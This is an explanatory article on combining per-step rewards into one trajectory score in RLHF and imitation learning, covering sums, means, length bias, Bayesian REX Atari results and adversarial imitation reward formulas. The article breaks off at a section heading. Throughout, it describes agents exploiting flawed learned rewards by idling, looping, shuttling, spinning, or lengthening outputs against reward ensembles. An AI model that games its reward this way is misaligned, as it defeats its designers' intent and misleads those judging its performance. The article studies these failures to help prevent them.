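# Turning per-step rewards into one trajectory score: sums, averages, learned pooling and length bias

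## How step rewards become one score, and where length enters

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a game-playing program, a simulated robot or a language model, by giving it numerical rewards for what it does and adjusting it towards behaviour that gets more reward. For many tasks, nobody can write down a suitable reward formula. A common remedy is to show people pairs of attempts, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to their answers. A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that assigns a number to behaviour. Training a policy (the rule the agent uses to choose its actions) with rewards from such a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

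Many reward models score each step, while the people who supplied the judgements compared whole attempts. An aggregation rule combines the step rewards into one score, usually by adding or averaging them. The choice between these two hardly matters for attempts of equal length, because both rank them in the same order. When lengths differ, the rule can favour the longer or the shorter attempt for reasons unrelated to quality. This is called length bias, and it can also come from the human judgements themselves.

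### From steps to a comparison

A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task, step by step: what the agent observed and what it did. For a language model it is one response, token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A segment is a contiguous piece cut from a trajectory. Write r(t) for the reward that the model gives to step t, and T for the number of steps. The main rules are then:

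- Sum, also called the return: R = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)
- Discounted sum: r(1) + γ r(2) + γ² r(3) + … + γ^(T−1) r(T), where γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less
- Mean score: M = R / T

Several other methods are used in practice. A soft maximum or soft minimum smoothly blends the step rewards, giving more weight to the highest or the lowest. With attention, the score is a weighted sum, and a network learns the weights together with the rewards. Truncation drops every step beyond a fixed number. Padding adds dummy steps to bring short trajectories up to a fixed length, so the reward assigned to those steps affects the score. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, analyse the product of 0-or-1 rewards, which they call the all-success outcome. This product equals 1 only if no step fails, so adding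 a step can lower it but never raise it.

Whatever the rule, call the resulting scores S(A) and S(B). The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons in 1952, assumes that the probability of preferring A depends only on the difference between them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S(A) − S(B)))

Two trajectories with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring trajectory's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. The loss is log 2, about 0.693, when the scores are equal, and it falls towards zero as the preferred trajectory's lead grows.

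Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought this recipe to deep networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. People compared clips of one to two seconds. Each clip's score was the plain sum of its predicted step rewards, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy to maximise the sum of the same rewards. They did not discount rewards within a clip, which amounts to assuming that the viewer doesn't care when things happen in the clip. Averaging the rewards instead needs only a small change to the loss. For example, *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (2025) multiplies the summed token rewards of each response by 1/T, where T is the response's length.

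### A constant that equal-length comparisons leave open

Add the same number c to every step reward. A trajectory of T steps now has the return R + cT, and the difference between two trajectories becomes

[R(A) − R(B)] + c × [T(A) − T(B)]

If A and B have the same number of steps, the second term is zero, so the shift changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. Equal-length comparisons, however many there are, therefore cannot distinguish a reward model whose step rewards average −1 from an otherwise identical one whose step rewards average +1. Under the mean, c cancels for every pair, whatever their lengths, since [M(A) + c] − [M(B) + c] = M(A) − M(B). Discounting the sum reduces the effect of length but does not remove it. The shift then adds c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) to the score, which grows in magnitude with T but never exceeds |c|/(1 − γ).

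Training a policy compares futures of different lengths, even if the annotators never did. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* with a small grid world where the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step on the way to a goal. The best policy takes the shortest route. If the step reward is shifted from −1 to +1, every optimal policy avoids the goal, because reaching it would end the rewards. Yet both reward functions generate the same preferences between segments of equal length.

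None of this does harm when every trajectory has the same number of steps. Ren and Xie work in that setting and note that uniform shifts of the return can't be identified but don't affect policy optimisation. When episodes can end early, the sign of the reward alone may determine whether an agent prolongs its attempt or cuts it short. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) tests for this fault with paired toy tasks. By default, the software library `imitation` stops with an error when a user tries to train any of three algorithms, including the preference-based method of Christiano and colleagues, on tasks with variable-length episodes.

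If the comparisons do not determine c, an engineering convention does. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to zero mean, noting that the learning problem leaves their position "underdetermined". Knox and colleagues report that other groups bound the output with a tanh function or penalise large weights. Under the zero-mean convention, a step of average quality gets a reward of zero and a below-average step gets a negative reward. That choice may be sensible for a given task, but it does not come from anything the annotators expressed.

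Knox and colleagues instead propose to anchor the scale by treating a finished episode as sitting in an absorbing state, a notional state it never leaves, where every step has a reward of exactly 0. A three-step segment that ends after one real step then has one learned reward and two zeros, so comparing it with a segment of three real steps makes the loss depend on c. They tested this on 1,812 human comparisons from a delivery game on a grid. When they removed the pairs with early-ending segments, the policy trained on the summed-reward model scored −12.7, on a scale where 0 is acting at random and 1 is optimal. When they kept those pairs and split the data into five or ten parts, every part yielded a near-optimal policy. They call the method imperfect because it assumes that people place zero value on the time after an ending, whereas an agent that finishes early may be free for other useful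 work.

A follow-up by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, explains more precisely when the constant c matters. In a task without discounting, its effect depends on loops, meaning paths that return to where they started. If some loop has a positive total under the learned reward, the agent can gain without limit by repeating it, so it never finishes. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish. The experiment compared summing a learned function as a reward, where c matters, with taking the highest-scoring action in each state, where c does not. Of 1,080 runs in small grid worlds, 75 showed a difference in performance, and in 73 of these the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method would do better.

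### A worked example

In this example, trajectory A has nine steps worth 0.5 each and one step, a clear success, worth 5. Trajectory B has forty mildly good steps worth 0.3 each, and trajectory C has a single step worth 1.

| Trajectory | Steps | Sum | Mean | Sum after subtracting 0.3 per step | Mean after subtracting 0.3 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9.5 | 0.95 | 6.5 | 0.65 |
| B | 40 | 12 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
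| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

B's raw sum is 2.5 higher than A's, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means a 92 per cent chance that a person prefers B. Subtracting 0.3 from every step puts A ahead by 6.5. The order flips once the subtraction exceeds 1/12 of a point per step. Comparisons between trajectories of equal length could never reveal this change. A's mean is 0.65 higher than B's both before and after the subtraction.

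But C, which stops after one decent step, beats A on the mean, though its sum is far lower. Another step worth r changes the sum by r, so continuing raises the sum whenever r is above zero, and c determines where zero lies. The same step changes the mean by (r − M)/(T + 1), so continuing raises the mean only if r is above M, the trajectory's average so far. If A's big success had come on its first step, an agent could have stopped there with a mean of 5. Each of the nine remaining steps would lower the mean, eventually to 0.95, even though all of them have positive rewards. Averaging therefore removes the dependence on c but introduces its own length bias, which favours stopping early after a high-scoring start.

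### Confidence and the size of the updates

The two rules also differ in how confident they make the model. Suppose A and B have the same number of steps, T, and A's steps are on average 0.1 better. Under the sum, A leads by 0.1 × T, so the probability of preferring A is 73 per cent at ten steps and more than 99.99 per cent at a hundred. Under the mean, the probability is 52.5 per cent at any length.

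People misclick and misjudge at some rate however large the gap between two scores, so a model should not be nearly certain of their choices. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the annotator answers at random, which keeps every prediction between 5 and 95 per cent. Knox and colleagues added a random-response term to their models of human choices between three-step segments, but the test loss did not change. Those segments were very short, though, and the case for such a term is stronger with longer ones.

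During fitting, the derivative of the loss determines how much each step reward changes. With a sum, it pushes each step reward in the preferred trajectory up by 1 − P, where P is again the probability the model already gives the recorded choice. With a mean, the push is (1 − P)/T for a trajectory of T steps. If people prefer A to B in the example, the mean-based loss moves each of A's ten step rewards four times as far as each of B's forty. The sum-based loss moves every step reward equally, and a long trajectory has more of them to move. But long pairs also reach P close to 1 sooner, after which they barely change the model.

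Step rewards fitted using a mean are on a different scale from those fitted using a sum. Predicting a preference with 90 per cent confidence requires a score difference of about 2.2. With a mean, the two trajectories' average step rewards must therefore differ by about 2.2, but with a sum over a hundred steps each, they need to differ by only about 0.022.

### What fitting can repair

Summing does not always favour length, because if the data contain pairs of unequal length, the fit can choose c to suit them. Suppose people consistently choose trajectories like A over trajectories like B. A summed model that starts with the raw rewards of the example predicts these choices badly and has a high loss, most of which it can remove by lowering all step rewards by 0.3. Where the data show that long, uneventful behaviour loses, a summed model can learn to give uneventful steps negative rewards.

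Three conditions have to hold. First, the comparisons must include clips of unequal length, as the derivation shows. Second, no later processing may undo the fitted value of c. Normalising the rewards to zero mean is harmless if all the clips were equally long, but otherwise it discards the value of c that the unequal pairs determined. Third, the step rewards must be able to take either sign. Some designs force them to be positive, for instance by passing the network's output through an exponential, so a longer trajectory that contains a shorter one always has the higher sum. Suppose people prefer an attempt that stops when the job is done to the same attempt with forty aimless steps appended. The model can shrink the rewards of those forty steps towards zero, but it can never give the shorter attempt more than a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. Its loss on such pairs therefore cannot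 fall below log 2, however much data it has.

The mean also cannot represent some preferences. Suppose people prefer collecting ten identical coins to collecting one, and each coin takes one step. Both trajectories have the same mean reward, so the model must score them equally. More training cannot change that either, unless the model's input includes how far along the trajectory a step is, in which case the model can learn to value later coins more.

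### Fitting with one rule, training with another

A reward model is used first to learn from comparisons and then to train a policy. The software does not force both stages to use the same aggregation rule. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms add up rewards along the trajectory, so a model that was fitted using the mean of its step rewards can easily end up having them summed during policy training.

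If people prefer A in the earlier example, a mean-fitted model with the raw rewards ranks the pair correctly, with 0.95 against 0.3. But a policy trained on the sum of those same rewards will move towards B, which earns 12 against 9.5. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons will not reveal this problem, because that test also uses the mean. Under a mean-based loss, c cancels for every pair, not only for pairs of equal length, so even a dataset full of unequal lengths cannot determine it. The summed objective then depends on a number that no comparison has constrained.

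*Token-level Proximal Policy Optimization for Query Generation* (2024) comes close to this situation. It trains a token-level reward model to match labels for individual tokens and to make the average token reward match a score for the whole sentence. LLaMA 3, a language model, supplies both the labels and the score. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, then trains the policy on the individual token rewards, multiplied by a length-dependent penalty to prevent overly long responses. Because the labels are absolute scores rather than comparisons, c is not arbitrary here. But if typical scores are positive, each extra token of ordinary quality raises the total without changing the average, so a penalty of this kind would be needed.

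Using the mean in both places avoids the conflict. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that operate computers, averages its step scores so that a run earns nothing extra for taking more steps. It adds this average to a score for the whole trajectory to get a single reward for each run. Training then compares eight runs at the same goal, subtracts their mean reward from each and divides by their standard deviation. A constant added to every step score shifts all eight rewards equally, so subtracting the mean removes it. If the system summed the scores instead, the constant would change each reward in proportion to the run's length, and subtracting the mean would not remove it. The drawback of averaging is that good and bad steps in a run receive the same credit, and *SeekJudge* leaves finer credit assignment to future work.

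### The rule and the data as separate sources

A learned reward can favour length even when the aggregation rule does not. Annotators may prefer long answers, or the better attempts in a dataset may happen to be longer. In both cases the bias comes from the comparison data, so changing the aggregation rule may not remove it.

*LaSeR* (2025) shows how summing rewards can itself create length bias. It examines an implicit reward for language models, computed by taking the logarithm of the probability a trained model gives to each token divided by the probability a reference model gives to it, then summing over the response. In 32 solutions to one competition mathematics problem, the running total rose with the number of tokens in every case, and longer solutions tended to finish higher. For text drawn from the trained model, the expected log-ratio at each token is a Kullback–Leibler divergence,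 a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is never negative. When these terms are positive on average, their sum tends to grow with length, even if nobody prefers long solutions. Wrong solutions in reasoning tasks also tend to be longer than right ones, so this bias tends to favour wrong solutions.

At the other extreme stands a model with no steps to add up. The reward model in *OR Else* (2026) reads a language model's internal state at the last token of a response and outputs one number for the whole. Its zero point is unidentified too, since the loss depends only on differences. But a shift there moves every response by the same amount, whatever its length, and so favours none. If such a model scores long answers higher, the explanation lies in the comparisons or in how the network processes long inputs. (This one truncates or pads everything to 512 tokens,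 which limits how much length it can respond to.)

A reward model can easily learn an accidental correlate of the preferences it is trained on. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted summed rewards to more than 52,000 synthetic preferences about a robot arm that should reach a target. The model predicted 96.6 per cent of held-out preferences correctly, but the policy trained on it reached the target 10 per cent of the time, against 83 per cent for a policy trained on the true reward. The arm had learned to fold up and spin. Length did not cause this failure, but a reward model can learn to rely on length in the same way when length correlates with the labels.

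Some of the correlation between score and length is legitimate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often rate thorough, well-supported answers above brief, vague ones, and that users sometimes explicitly ask for long answers. Forcing the correlation to zero could therefore remove something people want.

To tell whether a length bias comes from the data or the rule, one can refit the same comparisons under a different rule, or keep the rule and balance the data. Restricting the data to pairs of equal length removes any link between length and preference, but with a summed score it also removes the only comparisons that could determine c. Correcting a bias in the data this way can therefore allow the rule to introduce one.

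### When the total is the right target, and when the average is

Neither rule is correct in general, because the two express different aims. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, put this on a formal footing. They start from preferences between histories and list five axioms under which step rewards can represent those preferences. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility. The fifth concerns time, and it yields the recursion

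u(step, then history h) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(h)

where u is the value of a history and the discount γ may depend on the step. Whether the objective is a total, a discounted sum or a long-run average follows from the preferences, through γ, and is not a free choice for the engineer.

The total suits tasks in which amounts matter, such as coins collected, fuel burned, or time taken to reach a goal. In the grid world where each step has a reward of −1, every route has a mean reward of −1, but a five-step route totals −5 and a fifty-step route totals −50.

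Average reward suits tasks with no natural end, such as keeping a machine running. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) cites Sutton and Barto's textbook for average reward as a standard of optimality in such continuing tasks. It compares policies over the same, ever longer stretch of time, so no policy can raise its average by stopping. The mean score of a finite trajectory is instead divided by that trajectory's own length, so a policy can raise it by stopping early. This mean is easier to defend where the step scores are repeated readings of one quality, as in *SeekJudge*, and where a separate term checks that the agent finished the task.

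Knox and colleagues argue that people may instead judge a segment by how good the agent's decisions were, given where it started and where it ended up. Two segments in the grid world may each lose 2 points, one heading for the goal and the other away from it. The segments have the same sum and mean, but few people would rate them equally. Regret measures how far each decision falls short of the best available one. In the delivery game, a model based on regret predicted people's choices with a test loss of 0.573, compared with 0.620 for summed reward and 0.693 for guessing.

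## Atari: a policy that does nothing for 99,994 steps gets the highest predicted return

A summed reward model can learn where zero should lie if its training comparisons include trajectories of different lengths. Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), which learns rewards from ranked games, had such comparisons, but in three Atari games its learned reward gave the highest predicted return to a policy that never pressed a button. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) introduced the method, and *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) revised it. Both papers report average trajectory lengths beside the predicted returns, so readers can work out how the same policies would have ranked under the mean.

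### Twelve ranked games and a linear reward

The demonstrations came from an earlier method called T-REX, described in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019). For each game, they trained an agent on the true score with PPO, saved its policy at regular intervals, and recorded twelve full games from the saved versions. Ranking the twelve by score gives 66 pairs. The demonstrations are all weak. The best one scored 32 in Breakout and 1,332 in Beam Rider. They blanked out the score and the number of lives so that a reward model could not read them from the images.

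Bayesian REX first trains a network to turn each state, a stack of four video frames, into 64 numbers called features. The training tasks include predicting the agent's action, reconstructing the image and estimating how many steps separate two frames. The network then stays fixed. The reward of a state is a weighted sum of its features, w · φ(s), so the return of a whole trajectory is

R = w · φ(s₁) + … + w · φ(s_T) = w · Φ, where Φ = φ(s₁) + … + φ(s_T)

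The program computes the feature sums Φ of the twelve demonstrations once and stores them. It can then test any new weights w against all 66 rankings with a few multiplications, without running the network again. Because Φ is a total rather than an average, longer trajectories tend to have larger feature sums.

Many different weights fit 66 rankings about equally well, so Bayesian REX samples weights from the posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the rankings. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which proposes a small random change to w and accepts or rejects it according to how well the new weights fit the rankings under the Bradley–Terry model. Drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, a 2026 paper, still uses this kind of sampling as a baseline. To evaluate a policy, Brown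 and colleagues played it 100 times, averaged the feature sums, and multiplied the result by every sampled w. The mean of these products is the policy's predicted return. Their 5th percentile is a cautious estimate, since only 5 per cent of the sampled reward functions give a lower return.

The 2020 version also excludes any weights that give the worst demonstration a negative return. Brown and colleagues argue that this only shifts the range of returns, because affine transformations of the rewards don't change the likelihood. But adding a constant to every step's reward does change the likelihood, because the demonstrations differ in length. Better demonstrations normally get higher returns than the worst one, so the restriction favours weights that give the average demonstrated step a positive reward. The restriction can't fully explain the result below, though, because Brown and Niekum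 found the same fault with a uniform prior.

### The idle policy

The test policies A, B, C and D are snapshots of a PPO agent after 25, 325, 800 and 1,450 updates on the true score. In Beam Rider, a game about shooting enemy ships, their predicted returns rose in the right order. But their game lengths rose in the same order, which raised the suspicion that the learned reward added a small positive amount at every step. A long game would then get a high predicted return whatever happened in it. A no-op policy, which always chooses the action "do nothing", was used to test this. In Beam Rider it survived until the emulator timed out after 99,994 steps, scored no points, and got a predicted return of 102.5, against 57.6 for D.

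The table gives the 2020 results for Beam Rider and Breakout. The per-step column, which is not in the paper, is each published average return divided by the published average length. This ratio can differ somewhat from the average of the individual games' mean scores per step.

| Game | Policy | Steps | True score | Predicted return | Predicted return per step | 5th percentile of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
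| Beam Rider | A | 1,373 | 480.6 | 17.1 | 0.0125 | 7.9 |
| Beam Rider | B | 1,413 | 703.4 | 22.7 | 0.0161 | 11.9 |
| Beam Rider | C | 2,390 | 1,828.5 | 45.5 | 0.0190 | 24.9 |
| Beam Rider | D | 2,965 | 2,586.7 | 57.6 | 0.0194 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider | No-op | 99,994 | 0 | 102.5 | 0.0010 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | A | 203 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.0074 | 0.5 |
| Breakout | B | 608 | 15.8 | 6.3 | 0.0104 | 3.7 |
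| Breakout | C | 849 | 27.7 | 10.6 | 0.0125 | 5.8 |
| Breakout | D | 1,021 | 41.2 | 13.9 | 0.0136 | 6.2 |
| Breakout | Trained on the learned reward | 8,780 | 401.0 | 98.2 | 0.0112 | −370.2 |
| Breakout | No-op | 7,000 | 0 | 41.2 | 0.0059 | 1.0 |

The 2019 result for Breakout is more extreme. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and the no-op policy never releases the ball. Brown and Niekum report a predicted return of 6,256.2 for the no-op policy, compared with 21.5 for D and 2,030.4 for a trained policy that actually scored 419.7. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the 2020 predicted returns are 2,471.6 for the no-op policy and at most 56.0 for the other four policies.

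Two other games serve as a control, because doing nothing does not prolong them. In Space Invaders the idle player is shot after about 504 steps, and in Enduro, a car race, an idle player lasts no longer than a weak one. The no-op policy had the lowest predicted return in both games. So the learned rewards scored idling low here, but not where it added tens of thousands of steps. Brown and colleagues write that "most learned rewards for Atari will incentivize longer gameplay".

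Both the training data and the summing of per-step rewards contribute to this result. An agent that is getting better at these games usually survives longer, so longer demonstrations probably ranked higher. None of the twelve demonstrations was both very long and worthless, so nothing in the fit pushed the reward for an uneventful step down to zero. The model was fitted on games of a few thousand steps, and summing its rewards over nearly 100,000 steps turned that small error into a large total.

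### Dividing by length

Under the mean, the no-op policy in the Beam Rider table drops from first to last, with about 0.001 per step against 0.019 for D. The no-op policy also drops to last in the 2020 Breakout results, but the best policy, which scored 401, falls to 0.0112 per step, below C and D, which scored 27.7 and 41.2. Averaging corrects the no-op policy's rank but ranks the best policy too low, because most of that policy's advantage comes from breaking bricks for 8,780 steps.

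Averaging does not always remove the first error. In the 2019 Breakout results, the no-op policy earned about 0.063 per step, three times as much as D and nearly as much as the best trained policy (0.068). The reward model gave a waiting ball a higher reward per step than D's ordinary play, so "a small positive reward at every step" understates the fault. In Seaquest, the no-op policy earned 0.0247 per step, between C and D.

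A mean can also favour longer games when step rewards tend to rise during play. In a test by Brown and colleagues, one author played Space Invaders in eight deliberately different ways. Hiding behind a barrier without shooting lasted 938 steps and had a predicted return of 83.0. Shooting only the aliens in alternate columns scored 315 points but lasted 728 steps and had a predicted return of 56.2. Hiding also had the higher mean reward per step, at 0.088 against 0.077. When Brown and colleagues kept only the first 600 steps of each game, hiding had the lower predicted return, at 32.4 against 34.6.

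The two corrections give different results because hiding earned more per step later in the game. It earned about 0.054 per step in the first 600 steps and, by subtraction, about 0.150 per step afterwards, so lasting longer raised the average too. The way the features were trained may explain this rise. Their training includes the T-REX ranking loss, which compares snippets of equal length and never takes the better game's snippet from an earlier point than the worse game's. T-REX uses this rule partly to encourage rewards that increase as the game progresses.

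### The 5th percentile as a check

The first proposed remedy keeps the sum but judges policies by the 5th percentile of the predicted return. This works well in Beam Rider, where the no-op policy gets −1,557.1 and even policy A gets 7.9. It also puts the no-op policy last in the 2019 Breakout results, at −134.9.

The check fails on the 2020 Breakout results. The no-op policy gets 1.0, slightly above A, and the policy that scored 401 gets −370.2, by far the lowest. Brown and colleagues explain that no demonstration scored more than 32, so the rankings cannot rule out that only the lower layers of bricks should count. A low percentile can therefore mean that a policy is much better than anything in the data. Dividing by length would not help, because −370.2 would stay negative.

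In Seaquest the check fails outright: the no-op policy's 5th percentile is 842.5, and the highest of the other four is 25.4.

Summing step rewards explains both the success and the failure. A policy's return under any sampled w is its length times its average step reward under that w. In Beam Rider, the 5th percentile of the no-op policy's step reward is only about −0.016, but over 99,994 steps that adds up to about −1,600. Length magnifies uncertainty about whether a step's reward is positive or negative. If nearly all the sampled weights make an idle step's reward positive, as in Seaquest, length raises the 5th percentile along with the mean.

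The no-op policy's 5th percentile of 1.0 in Breakout also depends on when the game stopped. The policy ran for 7,000 steps in that experiment, but other Breakout results in the same paper list its length as 99,994 steps. At the same rate per step, the longer run would have a predicted return of about 589, six times the good policy's, and a 5th percentile of about 14, higher than any other policy's.

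More elaborate measures of uncertainty do not solve this by themselves. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, published in 2026, shows that disagreement between evaluators is blind to an error they all share. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes a case with language models, in which outputs doubled in length during training against an ensemble of reward models. Brown and colleagues also tried two alternatives to their posterior:

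- **Dropout**, which randomly switches off weights in the network. They fitted it to full trajectories, as they did Bayesian REX. In Breakout it gave the no-op policy a predicted return of 6,050.7 and a 5th percentile of 3,912.4.
- **An ensemble of five T-REX networks**, fitted to equal-length snippets. Its Breakout returns, measured relative to A, were −39,338.4 for the no-op policy but also −3,168.5 and −5,389.5 for two policies that scored about 400 and 390. A, which scored 1.8, came first.

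The ensemble has the opposite length bias. The two good policies and the idle one each lost between 0.37 and 0.40 in predicted return for every step beyond A's 203, almost regardless of what they did. Equal-length snippets don't determine the constant c, which seems to be negative in this game.

### Adding ranked rollouts

The second remedy adds two ranked games to the data. For Breakout, Brown and colleagues ranked one game from the policy trained on the learned reward above the twelve demonstrations and one game from the no-op policy below them, then drew a new sample of weights. The no-op policy's predicted return fell from 41.2 to −5.0. The predicted return of the policy trained on the learned reward rose from 98.2 to 606.8, with a 5th percentile of 289.1, and D's was now 26.3. Under the new weights, the sum and the mean both rank all six policies in the order of their true scores.

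For Seaquest, a single 3,000-step segment of idling was enough to lower the no-op policy's predicted return from 2,471.6 to −321.7. The predicted returns of policies A to D also fell, from 24–56 to 0.5–3.8. The weights have the same overall magnitude in both fits, so much of these policies' earlier predicted return probably came from how long their episodes lasted.

This remedy addresses the cause, because ranking a long, worthless game last supplies the missing evidence about c. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) makes a similar argument about robots. It reports that three reward models trained mainly on successful behaviour gave too much reward to unsafe or superficial attempts, and that modest exposure to real bad behaviour helped.

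But the Atari test was easy, because the added games came from the same policies that the new weights were then used to rank, and somebody had to think of the no-op policy first. The experiment re-scored existing policies and did not train a new one on the repaired reward.

### What training finds

The no-op results show that a reward learned from a fixed set of games can rank worthless behaviour above good behaviour when the worthless behaviour is unlike anything in the set. Because the no-op policy was written by hand, the results don't show that an agent trained on the reward would end up idle. In the 2020 experiments, PPO agents trained on the learned rewards did not end up idle, and scored between 5,500 and 5,900 in Beam Rider and about 390 in Breakout, far above the best demonstrations.

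Discounting is one likely reason. The evaluation summed the rewards from all 99,994 steps at full weight, whereas policy training normally discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a steady reward of 0.001 per step adds up to at most 0.1 and 0.019 per step adds up to 1.9, so the idle policy loses its advantage in Beam Rider.

Training did sometimes produce long, low-scoring games. In the 2019 Beam Rider experiment, a policy trained on the posterior's mean reward scored 878.7 in 8,228 steps, while D scored 2,618.5 in 2,963 steps. The mean-reward policy still had a higher predicted return than D (97.4 against 20.7). It was also ahead per step (0.012 against 0.007) and, in Brown and Niekum's figures, on the 5th percentile (61.2 against 9.6), so neither averaging nor the percentile check would have exposed its poor play.

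An early version of Bayesian REX also led an agent in Beam Rider to shuttle left and right between two of the enemies' firing lanes, which kept it alive for a very long time. Brown and colleagues later compared the first 2,000 steps of this policy with those of two others. The shuttling policy correctly had the lowest predicted return, at 28.8. However, a policy trained on the learned reward had a higher predicted return than one trained on the true score (68.1 versus 36.7), even though its true score was lower (649.4 versus 2,135.2). Length bias can't explain this error because all three trajectories had the same length.

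Processing the rewards between the two stages can also favour survival. To avoid problems with reward scale, T-REX passed each predicted reward through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, before giving it to PPO. A step worth 0 becomes 0.5 and a step worth −2 becomes 0.12. Every extra step then adds to the return, even if the fitted model gave that step a negative reward. This is the survival bias known from imitation learning. Both versions of Bayesian REX left the sigmoid out and reported better results without it. In Pong, T-REX favoured longer games without a significant win or loss. The T-REX paper attributes this to overfitting to poor demonstrations and does not test how much the sigmoid contributed.

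Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in Pong when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys. To test the effect of a fixed reward directly, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, predicted reward climbed while the true score collapsed. They found no lasting exploitation of this kind when they kept collecting comparisons of the agent's current behaviour, because annotators could mark down a bad new habit as soon as it became common. Tien and colleagues also observed that optimising a faulty learned reward moves the policy away from the data used to learn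 that reward. The Atari agents of both Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues learned from clips of equal length and received no signal when a game ended, so a correlation between length and preference in the comparisons cannot have caused their failures.

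## Step rewards that are always positive or always negative

The sigmoid in T-REX made every step reward positive as a side effect of rescaling. In adversarial imitation learning, the reward formula often fixes the sign. The agent learns from recordings of an expert, without being given rewards or comparisons. A classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and its output D is the probability that a step came from the expert. A formula turns D into a reward, giving higher rewards to steps that resemble the expert's, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the sum of these rewards. Training alternates between the policy and the discriminator, which learns from the agent's new steps each time. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016. Adversarial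 inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) followed in 2017 with a different reward formula.

### Three reward formulas

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that each commonly used reward formula can mislead the agent when episodes end early. The table gives the formulas' values, using natural logarithms.

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D), used by AIRL |
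|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | −2.303 | −2.197 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.303 | −0.105 | 2.197 |

The first formula is never negative, because 1 − D is never more than 1. Most implementations count all rewards after an episode ends as zero, so an extra step can only raise the return, however little it resembles the expert's behaviour. This effect, called survival bias, happens to help in tasks such as walking, where the episode ends when the robot falls.

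The second formula, log D, is never positive, so each extra step lowers the return and ending the episode prevents further losses. This termination bias helps when the task is to reach a goal quickly, but it can make imitation fail when the expert's skill is keeping the episode going. Suppose an expert balances for 1,000 steps and the agent copies it so well that D is 0.5 throughout. With a discount of 0.99, the agent's return is about −69.3. An agent that falls over on its first step, with a D of only 0.01, gets a higher return of about −4.6.

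AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but early in training the classifier easily identifies an untrained agent's steps, so D is low and most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents at this stage commonly learn to finish episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

### A loop that earns more than the expert's route

Their worked example has a start state, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes from start to middle to goal. The agent loops once on the way: start, middle, back to start, middle, goal.

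For each kind of move, a fully trained classifier outputs the move's share of the expert's steps, divided by that share plus its share of the agent's steps:

- Start to middle makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so D = 1/2.
- Middle to goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so D = 2/3.
- Middle back to start never occurs in the expert's data, so D = 0.

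Under −log(1 − D), these moves earn 0.693, 1.099 and 0. The paper gives the first two as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Changing the base multiplies every reward by the same factor, so it cannot change which route earns more. With natural logarithms and a discount of 0.99, the returns are:

- Expert's route: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.781
- Route with a loop: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.438

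In base 10 they are 0.773 and 1.059. The loop scores higher either way, because the agent collects the first move's reward twice and discounting barely reduces the reward for reaching the goal later. For the expert's direct route to score higher, the ratio of the first move's reward to the goal reward would have to be below (1 − γ²)/γ, which is about 0.02. The actual ratio is 0.63, so the discount factor γ would have to fall below about 0.73 for the direct route to score higher.

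Training the classifier further does not remove the incentive to loop. If the agent copies the expert perfectly, D is 0.5 on both of the expert's moves. The direct route then earns 1.379, and adding a loop raises the return to 2.045 even if the step back earns nothing.

The mean would rank the routes correctly here, because the expert averages 0.896 per step and the loop averages 0.621. But the reinforcement learning algorithms in these methods maximise a discounted sum, so Kostrikov and colleagues looked for a fix that keeps the sum.

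### Padding with a learned reward

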